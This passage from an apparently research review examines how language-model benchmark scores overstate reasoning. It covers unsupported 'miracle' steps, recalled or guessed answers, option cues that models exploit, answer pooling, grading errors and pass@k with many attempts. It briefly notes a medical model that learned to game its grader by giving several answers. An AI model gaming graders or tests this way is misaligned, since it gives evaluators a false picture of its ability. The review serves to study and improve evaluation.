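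The higher rate for miracle steps doesn't settle the question either. When a model writes a correct answer that its steps don't support, it may have recalled the answer, used a good cue or done computation it didn't write down. Any of these would make the answer easier to produce without written working. The sample is also small. If the comparison used only the 21 cases in the taxonomy, the 20-point difference amounts to about four problems.

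Recall is also compatible with a narrow effective answer space, because a memorised answer and a preference for multiples of 13 both narrow that space. The test therefore suggests only that the format's answer space is a poor guide to what this model could guess, which is a more limited conclusion than the paper's. Changing the radius from 13 to 17 would help to distinguish recall from a preference for multiples of the radius, because a memorised 468 would then be wrong but the preference could still help.

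### Different standards of proof

Standards of rigour can change the false-positive rate as much as the choice of model. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. The judges' guidelines specified which small omissions and mistakes were acceptable. Two judges independently graded about 10% of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs, which implies that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time.

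Judges graded solutions to 112 problems with checkable answers from 2025 contests, but only when the final answer was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar final-answer scores. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8 points and o3's by almost 30. Both models faced the same answer formats, so the formats can't explain this difference. Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems and in geometry.

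Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter standard in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new olympiad-level problems, and four language-model judges check each solution for generalising from examples, logical gaps, improper rounding and arithmetic errors. A solution must pass all four and have the right answer. On average, models got 43% of the answers right, but only 5% of their solutions passed every check. Grok 3 mini's score fell from 71.5% to 6%, and o3's from 37% to 21%.

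The four judges were between 71% and 96% accurate when compared with human labels on a development set, and the arithmetic judge was the least accurate. Any one judge can wrongly reject a sound solution, so judge errors may explain some of the drop. Most of the drop probably comes from requiring a complete proof, since 85% of all solutions failed the check for logical gaps. These models also date from 2025.

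*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), an engineering benchmark since revised to cover models from 2026, generates problems from 150 templates that also compute every intermediate value. A program recalculated the arithmetic shown in eleven models' responses and flagged results that did not follow from the numbers shown. The share of correct answers with at least one flag ranged from 0.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 23.2% for Qwen3-235B, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 14.3%. Qwen's rate is high partly because it shows more arithmetic, about ten checkable calculations per response compared with three for DeepSeek.

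Experts confirmed 171 of the 189 flags they decided on, so a flag usually means a real slip. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound. In a separate study of 300 responses, the program and a language-model judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in correct answers. When the researchers planted 60 misstated rules behind correct answers, the automatic numerical checks caught none, and each of four language-model judges identified at most about a third. The answers are mostly numbers that have to match closely, so the correct answers that follow these errors, too, are mostly not lucky guesses.

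Gull and colleagues also found that incorrect answers from the four lowest-scoring models still contained 46% to 59% of the expected intermediate values.

Formal proofs avoid disagreements between judges because a program can check every step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked 24 models to write, check and repair proofs in a logical notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt. Their checker ignores minor deviations in notation and identifies the first substantive error. On MATH-500, which grades only final answers, GPT-4.1 had scored 87.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91%, but on one of the proof-writing tasks GPT-4.1 scored 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%.

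Models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown those steps in isolation. A flawed step therefore doesn't always mean that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, since it may have failed to apply that knowledge while building a long argument. These tasks have no separate final answer to guess, so they can't be used to measure a false-positive rate for correct answers.

### Shortcuts on frontier science questions

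The most recent large audit, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), covers models released up to mid-2026. The researchers looked for solutions that replace an essential step with search, guessing, recall or unsupported assertion. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions written by experts. Three language models voted on each solution, but none judged its own work.

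| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers that used a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

The third column gives the share of each model's correct answers, not of all its answers. The two weakest models have the highest shares, but the others show no clear trend, although Ren and colleagues report that the share rises steeply as models get weaker. Gemini's low figure may be partly due to the voting rule. Gemini was one of the three judges, so only the other two voted on its solutions, and a shortcut counted only if both agreed. The same rule applied to GPT-5.2.

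Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution, and the judges agreed with them 75.4% of the time. The judges found 61% of the shortcuts the experts had identified and flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. Ren and colleagues therefore call all their rates lower bounds, but with those error rates, the judges would undercount only if more than about 30% of solutions contained a shortcut. A separate estimate based on the expert labels puts the shortcut rate for three of the models at about 37% in mathematics, 38% in chemistry and 22% in physics. The reported rate could be too high for a model like Kimi K3, which had only 12% of all its solutions flagged.

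Shortcuts were much more common on harder questions. Counting both correct and incorrect answers, the judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to contest problems and 37.4% of solutions to HLE questions. Most of the flagged solutions relied on a recalled or guessed formula or answer. Numerical search, enumeration and extrapolation from a few cases together made up 25% of the shortcuts in mathematics and 4% to 6% in the other two subjects. This breakdown is rough, because the experts and an earlier version of the judge chose the same category for only 48% of the shortcuts they both identified.

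Newer versions of a model usually took fewer shortcuts. On the same questions, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. Each family had a different judge, so the trends within a family are more reliable than comparisons between families.

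### When guess-and-check proves the answer

Finding an answer by search can be valid. One problem in the audit gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues classify this as a shortcut because the model used a numerical search instead of the intended derivation.

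But the search proves the answer, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes and the model found six verified primes that multiply to the given number. The audit's rules allow candidate testing when it is the accepted method and the check is conclusive. The only remaining objection is that the model did not use the technique the question was meant to test.

A chemistry solution has a clearer fault. The model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that this fits and stopped. It did not calculate the percentages for the obvious alternatives, thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled both out, so its work showed only that sulfate was possible. In another chemistry solution, which passed the audit, the model first derived an equation that the metal had to satisfy, then tried iron and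 used the equation to rule out the other candidates.

The prime search establishes the answer, but perhaps without using the skill that the benchmark is meant to measure. It seems harmless as training data, because the response is process-correct and the method works on other problems of the same kind, but it is weak evidence that a model can carry out a number-theoretic derivation. Recalling a salt without checking the other candidates neither establishes the answer nor uses the intended skill.

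An ordinary check for errors doesn't separate correct answers that used shortcuts from those that didn't. When Ren and colleagues ran one on 226 correct answers, it found no error in 15% of those that used shortcuts and flagged local errors in 53% of those that didn't. The same solutions can therefore have very different false-positive rates, depending on whether the rate is based on step errors or shortcuts.

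### What happened when prompts banned shortcuts

Ren and colleagues then told three of the models not to use shortcuts. They tried four versions of the instruction, each of which also let the model say it could not solve the problem rigorously. The table gives the results for each prompt, based on 1,008 solutions to contest and HLE questions.

| Prompt | Correct | Correct without a shortcut | Declined to answer |
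|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Lists the forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Requires proof that the answer is the only one | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Requires a derivation, but allows exhaustive search where appropriate | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Makes the model choose a method in advance and label its guesses | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

With the first three instructions, the share of correct answers fell by 2 to 4 points, while the share answered correctly without a shortcut hardly changed. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the lost score had come from shortcuts and that the models could not replace them with proper derivations. The strictest instruction lowered the share of correct answers by 8.2 points, 3.4 of which came from answers that had used no shortcut. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.2 points of such answers, while Gemini lost less than one.

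The standard prompt did not invite models to decline, so the comparison combines the effect of the ban with the effect of the invitation. The invitation probably matters, because models rarely admit failure on their own. Dekoninck and colleagues found an explicit admission in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and all but five of the admissions came from o3. The prompts and the judges also draw on the same expert labels, so the instructions may have led models to write in a way the judges approve of. On math contest problems, where the models were more capable, the share of sound correct answers rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when models were instructed to prove uniqueness, so some of the shortcuts had apparently replaced derivations that the models could do.

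### Comparisons between answer formats

In the human labels from Mang and colleagues, with both of their models combined, false positives made up 14% of correct answers on MATH-500, 41% on AIME 2024, 45% on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions and 53% on OlympiadBench, which has the widest range of answers. This suggests that guessable answers aren't the main cause of false positives, because the rate should then be lower on tests with more possible answers.

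Its questions also require more proof than a typical MATH-500 problem, which requires a calculation. One question was to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. The model suddenly proposed the correct pair, checked it only for n = 1 and gave it as the only solution. A complete answer would have needed to prove that the pair works for every n and that no other pair does.

IneqMath allows a closer comparison because its problems come in two formats within one area of mathematics. In bound problems, the model must find the best possible constant in an inequality, with no options to choose from. In relation problems, it must choose which of six options correctly relates two expressions. Random guessing is correct 17% of the time on these, and always choosing the option that is most often correct succeeds 26% of the time.

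| Model | Bounds, correct answer | Bounds, answer and steps correct | Relations, correct answer | Relations, answer and steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 47.4% | 4.5% | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| Grok 3 mini | 72.9% | 4.2% | 70.2% | 7.7% |
| o4-mini | 63.5% | 14.6% | 66.3% | 16.3% |
| o3 | 30.2% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 23.1% |

On average, about 91% of correct answers to bound problems failed the step checks, compared with 86% for relation problems, whereas guessing should make the rate higher for relation problems. Bound problems require more proof, since the solver has to show both that the constant works and that no better one does. With so many solutions failing for incomplete proofs, a modest effect of guessing would be hard to detect. The model with the most complete proofs, o3, did have a higher failure rate on relations (47%) than on bounds (38%). But those rates come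 from only 45 and 29 correct answers, respectively, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The shortcut audit offers some evidence in the other direction. Shortcut rates ranged from 16% on PHYBench, a physics test whose answers are formulas, to 42% on the mathematics questions in HLE. Ren and colleagues suggest that integers and names are easier to search for and check than formulas, though they don't claim to have shown causation. The subject explains part of the difference, because shortcuts were less common in physics generally. Within physics, the judges flagged 16% of solutions on the contest tier, which includes PHYBench, and 27% on HLE, but the two sets still differ in their questions and levels of difficulty.

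None of these studies gave models the same problems in a narrow and a wide format and graded the reasoning by a single standard. The closest comparison is Guo and colleagues' count on MMLU-Pro, where correct answers with flawed reasoning were less common when questions had ten options than when they had two.

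## Benchmarks re-run with the question or the options removed

Re-running a benchmark in an altered form provides part of the comparison that inspections of reasoning lack. It tests models on the same questions in two formats, but most researchers who do this grade only the answers, not the reasoning. Some hide the question and show only the options, so a score above chance must come from the options or from memory. Others keep the question and remove the options, withhold them until the model has finished reasoning, or mix them with options from other questions. The change in score measures how much the options helped.

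### How much the options give away

Choices-only accuracy is a model's accuracy when it sees the options but not the question. To find out how high it can go, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not trained on (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*). The last column gives the number of options at which random guessing would be equally accurate.

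| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Equivalent number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% | 1.2 |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 1.1 |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 2.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 2.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 2.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 2.0 |

MMMU-Pro consists of questions about images, and the classifier saw neither the image nor the question. For this classifier, the effective answer space of a ten-option question was only two or three options.

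MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, which lowers the chance score from 25% to 10%, but choices-only accuracy rose slightly. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by models are easier to tell apart from correct answers. The classifier reached 61% on an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a model.

These figures show what a model could learn from the options, which may be more than an ordinary test-taker uses. Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw just the options. Reinforcement learning on such questions is closer to fine-tuning, because it rewards any cue that reliably leads to the correct option. Guo and colleagues trained and tested their models on MMLU-Pro, so such cues could explain some of the gains in their option-count experiment.

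### Preferences for a position, a length or an odd one out

An answer-format prior is a model's tendency to choose certain answers regardless of the question. The model may favour a particular letter or position, the longest option, or the option that differs most from the others.

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, estimated position preferences by fitting a statistical model to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 questions. In it, the probability that a language model chooses an option is proportional to

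exp[(1 − G) × u + G × r]

Here u is the option's appeal to a model of that ability, including any constant preference for its position, and r is the model's preference for that position when it guesses. The weight G rises from 0 towards 1 as questions get harder for the model. Both kinds of preference added little to predictions of whether an answer would be right. Leaving out the guessing term lowered their accuracy from 83.95% to 83.80%, and leaving out the constant preference lowered it to 83.82%. Fei and colleagues switched off reasoning and used the probabilities of the first token, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

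A model's preference for one answer position can't raise its average score if a benchmark spreads its correct answers evenly, since always choosing C is then no better than a random guess. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, found little sign that such a preference raised scores on six video benchmarks. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to name a letter without seeing the question or the options, it scored close to chance. Shuffling the options or labelling them with digits changed no score by more than 1.3 points.

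Length and odd-one-out cues are more useful because they come from the way people or models write options. Choosing the odd one out worked so well on the original TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, that a second version replaced the four options with two. The classifier still scored 83% on that version.

GoldenSwag is likewise a cleaned-up selection from HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, but the classifier scored 93% on it and 87% on the original. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), an audit of multiple-choice benchmarks, found that the share of questions with options of uneven length had fallen from 52% to 43%, while the share with grammatical mismatches had risen from 68% to 79%. A repair aimed at one cue can leave others in place or add new ones.

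### Working out the hidden question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that a model that chooses correctly from the options alone may have made a legitimate inference rather than used a trick. They gave 12 language models only the options from three benchmarks, and GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on ARC, a school science test. Reasoning before answering improved accuracy without the question in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and with the question in at least 25.

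They then classified the strategies in 180 written explanations for ARC questions. Some relied on shallow cues. One question asked which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose a glass bottle.

More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements such as a spider eating grass, or tried to guess the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the correct option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Explanations that relied on shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong choice.

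A model might also remember the question, which Balepur, Desai and Rudinger could not rule out. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on four medical benchmarks, and the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of the hidden questions from the four options. Models that did well at this also did well on the ordinary test. Medical knowledge, memory of the benchmark and easy questions could each produce that pattern.

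Whether this inference is legitimate depends on what the score is meant to measure. Reconstructing a science question from its options takes knowledge of science, so the score partly reflects that knowledge. But a person who asks the same question without options gives the model no options to infer from, so the score will still overstate how often that person gets a correct answer.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues applied this distinction in their audit of 12 benchmarks. They counted a shortcut only if leading models chose the correct option without seeing the question and then failed to guess the question. On TruthfulQA, this lowered the estimated share of questions with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The 6% figure may be an underestimate, because the models guessed the question after choosing an answer, and a model that had picked an option for a shallow reason could still infer the question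 from it. They also found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so the models may have remembered some of them.

Badly written questions affected scores more than shortcuts did. The audit checked the questions against 19 writing rules, using language-model judges that agreed with human labels about 80% of the time. Across the 12 benchmarks, models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 83% on the rest.

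The audit also suggests that fewer lucky guesses explain only part of MMLU-Pro's lower scores. It found an implausible distractor in 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 7% in MMLU, and more than one correct option in 22%, compared with 10% in MMLU. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and it counts "zero" as correct but "does not change" as wrong.

### Removing the options, or holding them back

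Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks with five presentations:

1. The options without the question.
2. The question and options together, followed by reasoning.
3. The question alone, with a free answer.
4. The question alone, with the options shown only after the model had reasoned.
5. A version with a none-of-the-above option, which sometimes took the place of the correct answer.

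Models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered without options. OpenAI's o3 was an exception because it scored 77% without options and could gain at most 23 points.

Part of any such gap is ordinary guessing. To remove that part, Raman and colleagues defined exploitation in a way that is equivalent to

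E = A − [F + (1 − F)/k]

where A is accuracy with options, F is free-answer accuracy and k is the number of options. The expression in brackets is the score that the correction for guessing assumes, with F as the share of known answers. With four options and a free-answer score of 60%, that comes to 70%, so a model that scores 90% has an E of 20 points. Nearly every model had a positive E, and reasoning models generally had higher values than others.

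Reasoning models worked out a slightly wrong answer and picked the nearest option in only about 23% of the cases where they were right with options and wrong without them. The grading may account for some of the gap between scores with and without options, because the program that checked free answers could reject a correct number given to more digits than the answer key.

When models reasoned before seeing the options and then had to choose one in a single token, their multiple-choice scores predicted their free-answer performance well. Most reasoning models can't answer without reasoning again, but Qwen3 models have a setting that turns reasoning off. The Qwen3 models benefited more from seeing the options before reasoning than any non-reasoning model did.

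Raman and colleagues' options-only results appear to contradict those of Chandak and colleagues. After adjusting for the number of options, Raman and colleagues found that most models could infer less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's. The results probably differ because these models were only prompted, while Chandak and colleagues' classifier was trained on the benchmark's own cues. Even so, reasoning models got more out of MMLU-Pro's options than non-reasoning models got out of MMLU's.

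Options can also lower a score. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, gave five older models 300 school mathematics problems, both as short-answer questions and with five options, the last of which was "Something else". The models were significantly more accurate with short answers in 8 of 15 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 2. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave the right short answer 48% of the time but chose the right option only 12% of the time. Its reasoning was correct for 47% of the multiple-choice questions, so it often solved the problem but failed to choose the right option.

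### From a raw score to a free-answer score

A comparison of news chatbots shows how little of the gap the correction for guessing can explain. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search about that day's BBC reports, once with five options and once without. Three language models independently graded the free answers. The study reports percentages for 850 pairs of answers, which convert to these counts:

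1. With options, the chatbots were right 739 times (86.9%) and wrong 111 times.
2. If they guessed uniformly whenever they didn't know, one guess in five would be right, so 111 wrong guesses imply about 28 lucky ones.
3. Subtracting those leaves 711 correct answers, a corrected score of 83.6%.
4. Without options, the chatbots were right between 597 and 604 times, depending on the grader, or 70.2% to 71.1%.

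Uniform guessing thus accounts for about 3 points of the roughly 16-point gap between the two formats. If the chatbots always picked the right option on questions they also answered correctly without options, they must have chosen correctly on about 55% of the questions they could not answer without options. Blind guessing would give 20% with five options and 50% with two.

Options can help a chatbot in ways other than making a lucky guess more likely. It can search for each option, or use the options to tell whether the answer should be exact or approximate. If it finds a figure that isn't among the options, it can reject that figure and keep looking. Without options, it may report the figure, which might come from a different article on the same subject.

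On some tests, models do behave as the correction assumes. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuition about training neural networks, gave four models questions with 2, 3, 5 and 10 options. The curve that uniform guessing predicts explained at least 94% of the variation in each model's accuracy, although the fit also included a one-option case on which every model automatically scores 100%.

Uniform guessing can also explain why removing the options in *From Small to Large* widened the gap between smaller and larger medical models from 10.1 to 13.4 points. Guessing among four options shrinks differences between models to 0.75 of their size, so the correction divides 10.1 by 0.75, which gives 13.5. The wider gap therefore doesn't show that smaller models are better at exploiting options.

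### When the options help a video agent

Piercy and colleagues separated the effect of the options from the effect of the video. The table gives results for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Two language models judged the free answers, and a third step matched each answer to the closest option.

| Benchmark | Chance | Options, no video | Options and video | Free answer, by judge | Free answer matched to an option |
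|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 63.2% / 54.0% | 77.1% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 22.6% / 30.2% | 73.9% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 63.8% / 56.0% | 67.7% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 64.2% / 60.3% | 66.2% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 65.6% / 64.5% | 69.8% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 43.6% / 38.0% | 49.3% |

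Without the video, the model kept about half of its accuracy on average, and 29% of its advantage over chance. This differs from choices-only accuracy because the model could still read the question, so general knowledge could have helped as well as the wording of the options.

The study also tested three agents, systems that choose step by step which parts of a video to inspect. To test whether the options help an agent decide where to look or only help it pick an answer at the end, Piercy and colleagues let each agent search without options and revealed them at the last step. The scores were within 3.4 points of the ordinary multiple-choice scores in all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark. Most of the benefit of the options therefore came at the end, when the agent could compare them with what it had found.

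This differs from the finding that late options give little advantage when a model must answer in one token. Here, the agents could still reason about the options at the last step. Delaying the options keeps them from guiding the search but doesn't make the test free-answer.

### Pooling the options of several questions

Answer pooling keeps the options but makes elimination harder. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, took several questions about the same passage, image or topic, combined all their options into one list, and asked the model to assign an answer to each question. It could use each option only once. With N questions and M options in the pool, the chance of guessing the whole group correctly is

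(M − N)!/M!

For five questions with four options each, this is about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 when the questions are separate.

They call the resulting loss of accuracy the elimination credit, because a model that recognises the right answer should still find it in a longer list. The table gives results for QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. The middle column shows the score expected after pooling under uniform guessing, calculated from the multiple-choice score.

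| Model | Multiple choice | Predicted after pooling | Actual after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 94.3% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 84.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 78.1% | 69.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 70.4% | 56.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 65.9% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 62.5% | 46.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B lost 24 points, three times the loss expected from uniform guessing. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 25 to 46 points, compared with the 32 expected from uniform guessing. Unlike the medical result, this one suggests that weaker models depended more on eliminating bad options.

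The length of the pooled list doesn't explain the losses. In a control, Eltahir and colleagues kept the list equally long but replaced the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions. Every text model then scored at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice.

Some of the drop in scores may come from ambiguity instead. Screening found that for 7.5% of the QuALITY questions, another option in the pool might also be correct. This matters most for the strongest models, because they lose only a few points. All the models answered with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Pooling also still tests recognition, because the correct answer is always in the list.

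### Errors in grading free answers

When the options are removed, a person or a machine has to grade free-form answers. In answer matching, a language model grades a response by comparing it with a reference answer, rather than judging its correctness without one. Chandak and colleagues tested this on difficult problems from MATH, where a program can check the answers exactly. They used Scott's π to measure agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and about 0 meaning no better than chance.

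| Grading method | Agreement with exact grading |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Asking about each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Asking about each option separately gave an average score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the model often got credit for different questions under the two methods. A realistic average can therefore hide many errors on individual questions.

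Answer matching also agreed closely with human graders on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But without their options, many questions make no sense or have several correct answers. Dropping these removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share from science and mathematics. On the remaining GPQA-Diamond questions, free-answer scores were more than 20% lower than multiple-choice scores.

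The choice of judge matters more when the correct answer is a long description. On EgoSchema, the two judges accepted only 23% and 30% of Gemini's free answers, although matching assigned 74% of them to the correct option. Both judges' ratings averaged 58 out of 100, but Piercy and colleagues counted only ratings of at least 80 as correct, so most of the 50-point drop from multiple choice depends on that threshold. Matching has the opposite bias, because a vague answer can still be closest to the correct option.

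A model could also exploit the grader by giving several answers, as Taveekitworachai and colleagues' medical model learned to do. Chandak and colleagues didn't test for this, but they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores so that a suspicious difference stands out. Multiple-choice grading has its own problems. QBench-Video's official grading program scored one run without video at 17.3%, while a more tolerant program scored the same run at 50.8%. The official program rejected letters in brackets, which the model had used in 562 of its 868 answers.

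### Rankings, and tests of recognition

Models often keep similar rankings when a benchmark's format changes, even if their scores change. Removing the options lowered the six news chatbots' scores by 11 to 22 points each, but their order stayed the same with all three graders. With pooled options, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.87 to 0.97 on the main text benchmarks and 0.65 to 0.82 on image and video benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL3-8B fell from fourth to last of nine models. gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 3 12B swapped places on QuALITY, but that change is less certain because their pooled scores differ by only 2 points and rebuilding the groups can shift a score by up to 3.

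Answer matching changed the models' ranking more. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell considerably, while several proprietary chat models rose. In the *BenchMarker* audit, removing questions with shortcuts didn't change the ranking of ten models, but removing badly written questions moved some models by up to two places.

Multiple-choice results also predict how people rank models on open-ended requests. Fei and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 for raw accuracy and 0.92 for their ability estimate, which also uses the probabilities of the wrong options. They could recover most of their ability ranking from wrong answers alone. But the 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that the wrong option a model picks on a single question is often misleading about the mistake it made.

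Multiple choice can be a better test than free answers when the skill that matters is recognising a correct answer, such as picking the best of several drafts or deciding which of four proposed patches fixes a bug. Such requests seem to be a minority. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% resembled multiple-choice questions. For these tasks, it makes sense to show the options from the start, since elimination is part of the job. The wrong options still have to resemble the alternatives that the model will meet in practice, because a model that can pick a working patch from among three absurd ones may not be able to pick it from among three good attempts.

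## Scores that count the best of many attempts

Some studies give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. Researchers use this score, pass@k, to find out which problems a model can solve at all, however rarely. It gives a lucky guess the same credit as a sound solution, and every extra attempt is another chance to guess. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

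pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, researchers sample n responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k responses would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When k equals n, one correct response among 1,024 earns full credit. The table shows how often a uniform guesser would pass.

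| Possible answers | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 81% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 42% | 89% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 23% | 64% |

When a cue in the question narrows the plausible answers, a model usually needs fewer attempts to guess the right one. In the triangle problem described earlier, uniform guessing among the multiples of 13 would succeed within 256 attempts 96% of the time. A model that spreads its guesses widely will eventually hit the right answer, but more attempts don't help if it keeps repeating the same wrong one.

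### New solutions or likelier ones

RLVR usually raises accuracy on a single attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also gives a model new abilities or only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. One test is to give the base model, the version before RLVR, many attempts at each problem. If it then solves everything the trained model can solve, training seems to have added no new solutions, unless the successes that took many attempts were guesses.

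Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models scored higher with few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

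| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By the end of training, the model solved about 43 fewer Omni-MATH problems within 256 attempts than before. The loss took time to appear. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on Omni-MATH, and all six exceeded it on MATH-500.

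On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. The study drew 1,024 responses per problem for its AIME curves, and a uniform guesser would be expected to solve about 19 problems with that many attempts. Neither model was guessing uniformly, but with so many attempts the number of problems solved is weak evidence of reasoning.

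Yue and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways. They asked the base model for AIME answers without any reasoning and removed the problems it occasionally got right, which left 18 of 30. The curves on those 18 looked much the same. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one response with valid reasoning for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of its 25. On the filtered AIME set, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, after they excluded an ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

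These checks show that base models can find real solutions to hard problems. But the AIME counts are very small, and the filter misses answers that become guessable only after some partial work. Human readers can also miss errors. One of the two base-model responses that the paper prints as correct contains two addition errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. It then subtracts the second total from the first, so the errors cancel and the answer, 73, is right. The method is sound, but a strict grader would reject the response.

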